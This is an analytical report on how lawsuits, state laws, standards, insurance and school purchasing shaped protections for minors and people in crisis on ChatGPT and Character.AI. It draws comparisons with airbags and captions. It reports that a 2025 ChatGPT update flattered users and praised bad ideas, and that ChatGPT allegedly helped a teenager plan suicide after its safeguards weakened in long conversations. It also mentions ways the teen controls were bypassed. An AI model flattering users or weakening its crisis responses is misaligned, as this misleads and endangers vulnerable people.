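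*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. That protects existing minors' conversations, but it would not stop the new owner from admitting teenagers again. The announcement says only that the buyer is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026 and could still make the states' conditions part of its order.

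## ChatGPT: protections for teenagers and people in crisis

ChatGPT had been available for almost three years before OpenAI introduced parental controls, 34 days after a bereaved family sued the company. The delay was this long even though a lawsuit should give OpenAI a stronger reason to protect its users than Character.AI had. Character.AI had little money to pay damages, but OpenAI, whose value has risen above $850 billion according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), could afford almost any award.

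### From a stated age to a predicted one

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its terms of use set a minimum age of 18 until March 2023, when they began allowing teenagers aged 13 and over to use the service with a parent's permission. The company checked neither age nor permission. At the end of March, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because nothing kept children out. OpenAI restored the service there in late April after adding an age question at sign-up for Italian users.

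In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had first specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" and later added protections for known minors. Lenhart and Owens had found that social media companies also tended to design for an average user.

| Date | Protection | Who got it automatically | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Training to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively | Everyone | A few months |
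| By August 2025 | Stricter content rules for minors | Users known to be under 18 | At most 2 years 9 months |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Nobody; parent and teenager had to link accounts | 2 years 10 months |
| October 2025 | Model update for signs of distress | Users of the default model | 2 years 10 months |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Users the system judged to be under 18 | Almost 3 years 2 months |
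| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Users with a stated or predicted age of 13 to 17 | Almost 3 years 9 months |

Teenagers who gave their real age therefore had a shorter protection lag than those who didn't. Age prediction matters more for ChatGPT than for many other products. Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety and used to run youth policy at Meta, argues in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that ChatGPT lacks other barriers such as credit card checks, which makes prediction "the first line of defense".

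The parental controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off voice, memory or image generation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Linking the parent's and teenager's accounts also turned on stricter content rules. If the system detected possible self-harm, trained staff reviewed the case and contacted the parent when they saw signs of acute distress. The teenager had to accept the link and could later remove it, but the parent would be notified. Very few families have used such controls on social media.

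ChatGPT for Teens applies more of these protections without a parent's involvement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, along with break reminders and a ban on romantic language. The chatbot is also not supposed to imply that it has feelings. In Axios's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that teenagers would go to a less safe version if there were no safe one. Meta made a similar argument about teenagers leaving Instagram. This is a good reason to offer teenagers a protected service, but it does not explain why the protected version came almost four years after the unprotected one.

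### People in crisis

People in crisis got a default protection within months of launch, but it did not work reliably. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. A short test could miss this failure, as with the talking bear Kumma. The people most at risk may also be those who talk to ChatGPT longest.

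OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. The last column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in the same month as the paper.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
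| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. The numbers also aren't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many suicidal users. But small error rates matter at this scale. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the users in the first row, that would be 12,000 people a week.

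Using its own definitions, OpenAI estimated that an update on 3 October 2025 had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, and agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. The two results are not directly comparable because they used different older models.

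The same post shows how weak the previous safeguards were. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard only 27% of the time in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 92% after the update. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use was far lower. But the company was still working on better tests for mental distress when it launched GPT-5, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It did not add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for new models until October.

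In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which help the model recognise danger that builds up over time. The company called recognising such danger a difficult, long-term problem. The problem is closely related to the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in 2025.

### The update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI can remove a harmful design quickly when ordinary users notice it. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

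OpenAI explained in May that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This may have weakened other signals that had kept the model from being too agreeable. Before the launch, a few expert testers had felt that something was wrong, but users in a small trial liked the new version, and the company had no specific test for excessive agreement. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

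Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking. The quick withdrawal is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. But a company that trains a model on what users like can make it flattering without intending to, and will have little commercial reason to check for this. Flattery is most dangerous for someone with delusions, who may also be the least likely to give it a bad rating.

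### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that the chatbot had helped him plan his death, offered to write a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. He died two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have caused his death.

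The parents also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If so, the company could detect the danger but had not connected detection to an effective response. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards and using the service without a parent's permission.

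The 100 referrals are compatible with the family's account, because OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could first suggest a hotline and later give harmful answers. The argument about permission is weaker because the company had not asked for proof of it. In August 2026, Axios described the case as one OpenAI still faced, and no court had yet decided what caused Adam's death.

Several protections followed the lawsuit closely. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published its post on the weaknesses of its safeguards. It wrote that it had planned to publish the post after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company set out a 120-day programme of improvements a week later. OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September.

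OpenAI had been working on users' mental distress before the lawsuit and had published an earlier post about it that August. It also faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who wrote to the company about child safety in early September and whom it consulted on the parental controls. They had unusual influence because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business, a restructuring it completed that October. The lawsuit probably brought some of the changes forward, but billions of dollars of investment in OpenAI also depended on the officials' approval.

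### Whether competition shortened the testing of GPT-4o

The Raines also claimed that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, and that this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, where Google announced new versions of its rival model, Gemini.

The claim about testing predates the lawsuit. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to finish tests in a week to meet the May launch date. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the testing team confirmed the schedule had been tight, but said the team had completed the tests.

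OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Days after the launch, Jan Leike, who had helped lead research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His criticism concerned the company's priorities over several years rather than this launch in particular.

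An employee partly confirmed that OpenAI rushed the tests, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. The claim that it rushed because of Google is based mainly on the timing, which could reflect a wish for publicity as much as a fear of losing customers.

The short schedule is harder to connect with Adam Raine's death. The tests in the *Post* report covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and several more weeks of them might never have included a long conversation with a suicidal teenager. OpenAI's lack of routine testing for such conversations may have been the more relevant failure. That gap lasted through the 15 months between the launches of GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a rushed schedule cannot fully explain it.

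According to Top Class Actions (2026), Florida makes the broader claim that OpenAI released products without adequate safeguards in order to compete. OpenAI disputes the state's allegations.

### Tests of the teenage protections

Soon after the parental controls appeared, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. OpenAI had acknowledged that a determined user could bypass them.

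The Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, ran a larger test for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched, using the same kinds of accounts. The teenage version reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to suggest crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Some results were worse than before the launch.

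Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggested to the institute that alerts depended more on an account's history than on how serious a message was. Teenagers could also leave the study hours their parents had set by deleting a short prefix from their message.

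OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts, but not the missing crisis referrals, which do not require a parent. The institute says it confirmed its accounts were in the teenage version before it repeated the tests. However, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the teenage settings did not necessarily cause the worse results. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which makes a bias against the company less likely.

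In these tests, age prediction never moved accounts registered to adults to the teenage version over many days, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as the topics a person discusses, the hours they are active and the age of the account. A new test account provides few of these signals, so the system may do better with real teenagers. But a teenager who opens a new account with a false birthday would look much like a tester to the system. OpenAI had promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) to choose the safer version when it lacked enough information.

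ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and resented having to prove their age. They can do so by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but not the document.

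Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would place 90 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version, so a third of the people there would be adults, while ten minors would keep the adult version. OpenAI could misplace fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence, but more minors would then keep the adult version. It has not published error rates that would show how it balances these two errors.

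Sorting users by age also has a commercial benefit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to give adults access to some content it had previously restricted, and needed age checks first. In the earlier two-period example, this would raise the extra revenue from protection (v), because the system that restricts teenagers also lets the company sell a less restricted product to adults.

### What the new laws require

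Two states have passed laws on companion chatbots that may cover ChatGPT.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| People in crisis | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent suicidal content, refer the user to a crisis service and publish the procedure |
| Disclosure | Tell all users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Tell users if they could mistake the chatbot for a human |
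| Known minors | No separate rules | Reminders every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit images |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users; at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws prohibit companies from operating a companion chatbot without a crisis procedure, so a new product must have one from its first day. Neither law requires the company to show before launch that the procedure works, whereas American toy makers must show that their toys meet lead paint limits before selling them. California's duties to minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

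It is unclear how far the laws cover a general assistant. California's definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which plausibly describes ChatGPT. New York's is narrower because it includes only chatbots that also ask personal questions without being prompted. OpenAI offered crisis referrals and break reminders before either law took effect, so the laws are more likely to affect companies that had neither.

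A second, stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Companies would therefore have had to consider those risks before launch. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that it could lead to a complete ban on minors using such products.

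Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* that Congress "has essentially refused to address" the risks AI poses to children. The existing children's privacy law covers data collection but not what a chatbot says. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate under its general powers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from engagement. This type of inquiry gathers information and cannot itself require changes. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

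### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general went from requesting safeguards to suing in less than a year. In December 2025 a bipartisan group asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and others for stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state brought product liability, negligence and deceptive practices claims and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

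Florida claims that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification "whatsoever". That claim is incomplete, because although OpenAI did not require proof of age, it had begun predicting users' ages more than four months earlier. The state's claim that parents get no alerts unless they and their child have chosen to link their accounts is better supported.

Later in June, OpenAI disclosed a subpoena from several states as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Fortune (2026) reports. New York and California lead the investigation, which also covers older and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

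On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust while misleading the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states seek penalties, damages and changes to the product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens appeared that August, though the states doubt that the current version is safer. Even if the new protections work well, OpenAI could owe damages for the years without them.

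OpenAI responded that it had protections many rivals lacked and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of acting before competitors, as one did for television makers, but OpenAI does not need its rivals' cooperation to make its parental alerts work.

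### Protections on the first day of later products

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI in October 2024 does not seem to have prompted the whole industry to launch chatbots with better protections for minors over the following year.

| Product | Launch | Protection for minors at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI app | April 2025 | Company guidelines still allowed romantic conversations with children |
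| xAI's companions | July 2025 | Sexualised character in an app rated for ages 12 and over |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 2025 | Stricter content rules for known minors; no parental controls |
| OpenAI's Sora video app | September 2025 | Parental controls; daily limit on videos in teenagers' feeds |

Meta's AI characters are weak evidence of the lawsuit's effect, because Meta introduced the first of them in 2023 and let users create their own from July 2024, before the lawsuit. They are better evidence of what prompts a company to fix a safety problem. Meta removed the passage on romantic conversations after Reuters asked about it in August 2025, and announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it built a new version.

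Sora was the only one of the four to launch with parental controls, and the only one to launch after the Raines had sued. OpenAI had released the same controls for ChatGPT one day earlier, so extending them to a second product took relatively little work. Most of Sora's controls were optional. For example, a linked parent could turn off the personalised feed or direct messages, but a teenager without a linked parent kept the personalised feed.

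Four products are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in more than their launch dates. xAI has marketed its chatbot as less restricted than others, so it may have ignored a warning that a more cautious company would have acted on. Still, the comparison fits the view that a lawsuit mainly affects the company being sued. Character.AI acted after Garcia sued it, while OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until 11 months later, after a family had sued it too.

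## How liability, standards and procurement compare across the cases

The table below gives the main protection in each of the eight cases and covers two devices for screen readers. The lever listed is the pressure with the best evidence behind it.

| Protection | Protection lag | Lever | When it acted | Evidence that the lever caused the change | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions on televisions | 52 years | Standard | After launch, but before the sale of each new set | Strong | Yes, but programmes needed a second law |
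| Screen readers on the iPhone and Kindle | Just under 2 years; 2 years 9 months | Disability complaints; refusals to buy | After launch | Weak for the iPhone, moderate for the Kindle | Yes, but some later Kindles had no speech |
| Limits on magnet sets | Over 13 years | Standard | After launch | Strong | Injuries fell under the first restrictions; too early to judge the second rule |
| Private uploads for teenagers on YouTube (Children's Code) | About 16 years | Standard | After launch | Moderate | Unknown |
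| Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram | 10 years 9 months to 14 years 8 months | Threat of lawsuits and new laws | After launch | Moderate, but unclear which threat mattered more | Partly |
| Daily time limit in Meta's settlement | About 16 years 4 months, if on time | Liability | After launch | Strong | Not yet in force |
| End of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | 3 years 2 months | Liability and questions from regulators | After launch | Moderate | Unknown |
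| Age prediction in ChatGPT | Almost 3 years 2 months | Liability and pressure from state officials | After launch | Moderate | Partly |

All of these protections came after launch, partly because people study cases in which something went wrong. The lags are also a poor measure of how quickly each lever works. For example, the 52 years for captions include decades before closed captions existed.

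Counting from the first formal step is fairer. ChatGPT's age prediction arrived about five months after the Raine family sued. Character.AI's restriction came 13 months after Megan Garcia's lawsuit, and the talking Kindle menus came 14 months after the suit against Arizona State University. The delays were longer after laws and government lawsuits. Caption decoders became compulsory two years and nine months after the president signed the law, and Meta's time limit is due three years and four months after the states sued.

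Private lawsuits therefore look faster, but they involved products that companies could change or replace within months. OpenAI and Character.AI had also begun work on some protections before anyone sued them.

### When a lawsuit works better than a rule

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability has an advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risk, because a company that expects to pay for harm can use what it knows. Regulation has an advantage when the company could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favors liability, because courts spend money only on the cases that reach them, whereas a testing rule imposes costs on every manufacturer, including those whose products are harmless.

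For lead paint, these considerations mostly favour a standard. Regulators know that lead is dangerous, and a parent whose child develops learning difficulties years later may never connect them with a toy. Instagram is harder to classify. Meta had its own forecasts of how many unwanted interactions private accounts would prevent, which favours liability. But Section 230 and the difficulty of proving what caused a teenager's illness made successful lawsuits less likely, which favours regulation.

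*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, two companies might sell products that look alike to a regulator, even though one is much more dangerous.

| Harm caused | No protection | Basic protection, costing $4m | Full protection, costing $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
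| Low-risk product | $10m | $3m | $2m |
| High-risk product | $60m | $30m | $10m |

The total cost of harm and protection is lowest, at $27 million, when the low-risk product has basic protection and the high-risk product has full protection. A regulator who cannot tell the two products apart has to set the same standard for both, which raises the total to $41 million if the standard is basic or $32 million if it is strict.

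If there is no standard but the companies pay for half the harm they cause, the maker of the high-risk product chooses full protection. The other company chooses none, because $5 million in damages is less than $4 million for basic protection plus $1.5 million in damages. The total cost of protection and harm is $30 million. Adding the basic standard lowers it to $27 million, because the low-risk company must then provide basic protection, while liability still leads the high-risk company to provide full protection.

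### The dispute over product liability

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) questions whether lawsuits by injured customers are worth their cost. Such suits can make products safer, raise the price of dangerous products so that people buy fewer of them, and compensate victims. But customers may already avoid dangerous products, regulators may already require safe ones, and many victims have insurance. The benefit of lawsuits is only what they add to these protections, and the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar victims receive.

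Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three products:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, and it fell more slowly after liability expanded.
- John Graham's analysis of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 detected essentially no effect of liability. In five case studies of vehicle defects, Graham concluded that the improvements would eventually have happened without lawsuits, although lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
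- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine did not change.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong, as they expect them to be for many widely sold products. They consider the case stronger for products with few buyers and when the victims are not the company's customers.

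Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that these studies measured what happened when courts moved from negligence towards stricter liability for defective products, not how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual, because pilots have an obvious interest in safe planes, and biology and regulation limit how far manufacturers can redesign vaccines.

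Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what to change. They add that lawsuits can uncover dangers that customers and regulators then act on, so removing liability could also weaken the pressure from regulation and reputation. Because the public learns of a danger slowly, many people may be hurt before sales fall.

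Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that compensation is valuable even when it is incomplete. In one of their examples, a driver with $70,000 of uninsured losses settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after paying a lawyer and an insurer. The driver is $40,000 short, but much better off than with nothing. They also argue that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer to account, a consideration that Polinsky and Shavell leave out of their calculation.

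Polinsky and Shavell (2010) stood by their conclusion in a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. The evidence does not settle the dispute, because failing to detect an effect in accident statistics does not show that there is none.

Most of the products in the table, however, did not meet the conditions that would make liability unnecessary. Teenagers did not pay for Instagram, so damages could not warn them of the danger by raising its price. Users could not easily see the harm, and no regulator had approved the design before launch. Even in the toy market, where parents do pay, companies that had recalls lost little more business than companies that did not. Instagram and ChatGPT are among the most widely used products in the world, but their popularity did not create the strong market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell expect.

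### What liability achieved

Liability worked best as a threat. Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products long before any court decided whether they were responsible for a death. Graham's finding that lawsuits sped up changes in cars fits these cases better than the idea that companies act only when a court makes them.

The threat of liability still depends on what plaintiffs can prove. Meta's forecasts were unusually good evidence for private accounts, but account privacy was not among the design features that the federal court let the states pursue. Lawyers choose claims that can survive in court, so the protections they obtain may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

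Plaintiffs also need a defendant that can pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed. A lawsuit puts much less pressure on companies that haven't been sued than on the defendant.

### What standards achieved

A standard works best when an inspector can easily tell whether a product meets it. An inspector can see whether a television displays captions, and the manufacturer cannot remove the caption circuit after the sale. The earlier failures came from missing tests for lead paint, rules too narrow to cover magnet sets sold to adults, and weak enforcement that left Ofcom's fines unpaid.

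The American airbag rule shows that a standard that lets companies choose the cheapest way to comply can produce a default protection that users soon turn off. Regulators wanted "passive restraints", which protect people who do not fasten a seat belt, but they let manufacturers choose the technology. Almost all manufacturers planned to use automatic belts that owners could detach. The government withdrew the rule in October 1981, arguing that once people had detached the belts, they would be no more likely to use them than ordinary ones.

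The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary in 1983, and a new rule followed in July 1984. It covered 10% of cars in the 1987 model year and all cars by 1990. During this phase-in, the government encouraged better technology by letting manufacturers count each car with airbags as one and a half cars. According to a history of the rule published by the California Air Resources Board, Congress finally required airbags in a 1991 law. An inventor had filed the first patent application for a car airbag 39 years earlier, in 1952.

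The other problem was that a standard that protects the typical user can create a new danger for a vulnerable group, in this case children. In 1986 Ford told regulators that passenger airbags could endanger children sitting out of position, and asked for more time to solve this. The 1991 law made passenger airbags compulsory in new cars by September 1997. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that the airbags harmed some children and small adults, and carmakers and safety groups then had to persuade parents to put children in the back seat.

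### Government cars with airbags

The US government also tried to promote airbags by buying them. After withdrawing the rule in 1981, Raymond Peck, the head of the road safety agency, looked for other ways to keep the technology from being abandoned. Ford was still paying for an unused pilot production plant. The government requested bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags, and Ford supplied them as 1985 Tempos. The extra cost was about $1,050 per car, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), or roughly $5 million in total.

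In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1985) said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone and encourage private businesses to buy them. Ford hoped private fleet orders would bring the total to 35,000 cars.

An article in The American Prospect, co-written by someone who had lobbied for the purchase, credits the purchase with prompting Ford, and then Chrysler and others, to offer airbags to the public. But very few people bought them at first. Ford charged more than $800 for the option on the 1986 Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz. An insurers' research group had expected sales of about 17,500, or 5% of the two models, but Ford had sold only 749 by February 1987. In May it temporarily cut the price to $295.

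The 1984 rule better explains the later growth. In March 1987 the government agreed to let carmakers satisfy the rule until September 1993 with a driver airbag and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Ford had said that with this concession it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year. The three big Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly 2 million in 1990, the first model year the rule covered every car.

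The purchase provided experience with airbags in use. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) records 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in government Tempos and specially fitted police cars. Nobody was known to have been severely injured in these crashes. Two airbags inflated without a crash in parked, empty cars, and engineers then changed the designs.

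GAO had warned that the projects were too small to prove statistically that airbags saved lives. They were better suited to showing that Ford could make airbags and that drivers would accept them. Albaum, an insurance executive who sat on the board of a group that campaigned for airbags, thinks Peck's efforts helped make airbags available before the rule took effect. Government purchasing therefore probably helped the technology survive, while the rule created most of the market.

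### Schools as buyers of AI

Schools could in principle do for children what the government tried to do for drivers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for AI products in English schools, covering filtering, monitoring, and pupils' mental health, emotional development and protection from manipulation. A tool should look for signs of distress and alert the school's safeguarding staff, according to Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*.

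The education secretary said the new sections were meant "to get ahead of emerging harms", but also cited "high profile cases" that had raised concern about chatbots and self-harm. The sections came about five months after the Raine lawsuit, so they were partly a response to harm that was already public.

At least one supplier, Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials, has responded by saying that its AI tools exceed the standards (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*). This is weak evidence about commercial companies, because Oak already builds tools specifically for education and depends on the government that wrote the standards.

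The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes thousands of American school districts negotiating separately with suppliers, often without the expertise to check claims about accuracy or bias. Most districts use purchasing procedures designed for ordinary software. Chicago Public Schools requires approval before pupils can use an AI tool, but it defines approval in terms of privacy, security and confidentiality. A chatbot could meet those requirements and still respond badly to a suicidal pupil.

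Even a large buyer can choose badly. Education Week (2026) reports that Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later went bankrupt and whose founder faces fraud charges.

There is no good evidence that school purchasing produced the protections for minors in ChatGPT or Character.AI. The companies behind them offered their apps directly to teenagers, so they would have kept those users even if schools had refused to buy. Schools might have more influence if they required a supplier to protect children in its consumer products too, but a supplier with far more users at home than at school could give up the contract.

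### Standards in court

A standard can also make a lawsuit easier. Without one, the two sides in a negligence case may hire experts to argue about what a careful company would have done. If a law required the missing protection, American courts often treat the violation as proof of negligence, or at least as evidence of it. The plaintiff must still show that the violation caused the injury. California's companion chatbot law itself lets injured users sue over violations of its safety rules.

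The same standard can protect a company that meets it. Goldberg and Zipursky note that courts consider compliance when deciding whether a company was at fault, and that some states allow it as a defence. If the standard is out of date, this protection gives the company less reason to exceed it.

A federal standard can block a lawsuit. People injured in cars without airbags sued manufacturers for leaving out a technology the companies knew could save lives, and many obtained settlements. In 2000 the Supreme Court ended such claims over cars that complied with the 1984 rule, because the government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among different restraints. The government wanted to give the industry time to develop better technology, but allowing that choice also removed the threat of damages for choosing a less protective restraint. Legislators can avoid this result by stating that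 a standard is only a minimum and does not prevent lawsuits.

### What insurers can add

Insurance can make a company pay for risk before anyone is hurt, but it also weakens the company's reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. As Trout explains, insurers reduce harm only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. They can charge careful companies less, inspect them, refuse to cover companies that lack certain protections, or require companies to pay part of each claim.

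In the earlier example of the judgment-proof problem, insurance gave a chatbot company worth $50 million a reason to buy an $8 million protection, but only because the insurer could see the protection and lower the premium. If the insurer cannot see it, buying it saves the company nothing on premiums. A deductible would not help much, because it would have to exceed $100 million, twice what the company is worth.

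An insurer needs reliable tests, just as a regulator or a school does. An insurer that asked only whether a chatbot had parental controls would have treated OpenAI's as complete, although testers later found that no parent with a newly linked account received an alert.

Trout finds that insurers can improve safety less for product accidents than for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already put some pressure on companies to make products safe. That pressure is weak when users cannot see the harm, so insurers may be able to improve safety more for chatbots than for ordinary products, though none of the eight cases tests this.

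Insurers can also campaign for better standards, since fewer injuries mean fewer claims. When the government withdrew the passive restraint rule in 1981, the insurer State Farm led the lawsuit that overturned the decision. Each injured driver, by contrast, had too little at stake to challenge a federal rule.

### Burdens on new companies and loss of privacy

The fixed costs of testing, age checks and legal advice are hardest on small companies, as they were on small toy makers. Liability can also discourage new products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find innovations harder to assess than familiar products, and that a bias against new risks would deter products that are safer overall.

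Congress created a federal compensation scheme for people injured by vaccines, partly because lawsuits might have made vaccines too expensive or unavailable. A similar fund could pay people harmed by AI products without a trial over fault, but it would do little to make those products safer unless companies with worse safety records paid more into it.

Age checks collect personal information from adults as well as children, and monitoring can intrude on the children it is meant to protect. According to Education Week, students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have sued school districts over Gaggle, a system that scans pupils' accounts for safety risks, arguing that its use violates their constitutional rights. Captions and screen readers don't raise these privacy problems, because anyone can turn them on without proving a disability.

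### Leaving the group out

A company can also comply with a safety rule by refusing to serve the people the rule protects. Using the numbers from the two-period example, suppose a law forbids serving a group of 2 million people without a protection that costs $10 million to build and reduces revenue by a net $3 per member in each period. If the company can launch on time for everyone else, it will serve the group only if each member would otherwise bring in more than $5.50 per period. For a group of 200,000, the threshold rises to $28. Companies are therefore more likely to exclude smaller or poorer groups.

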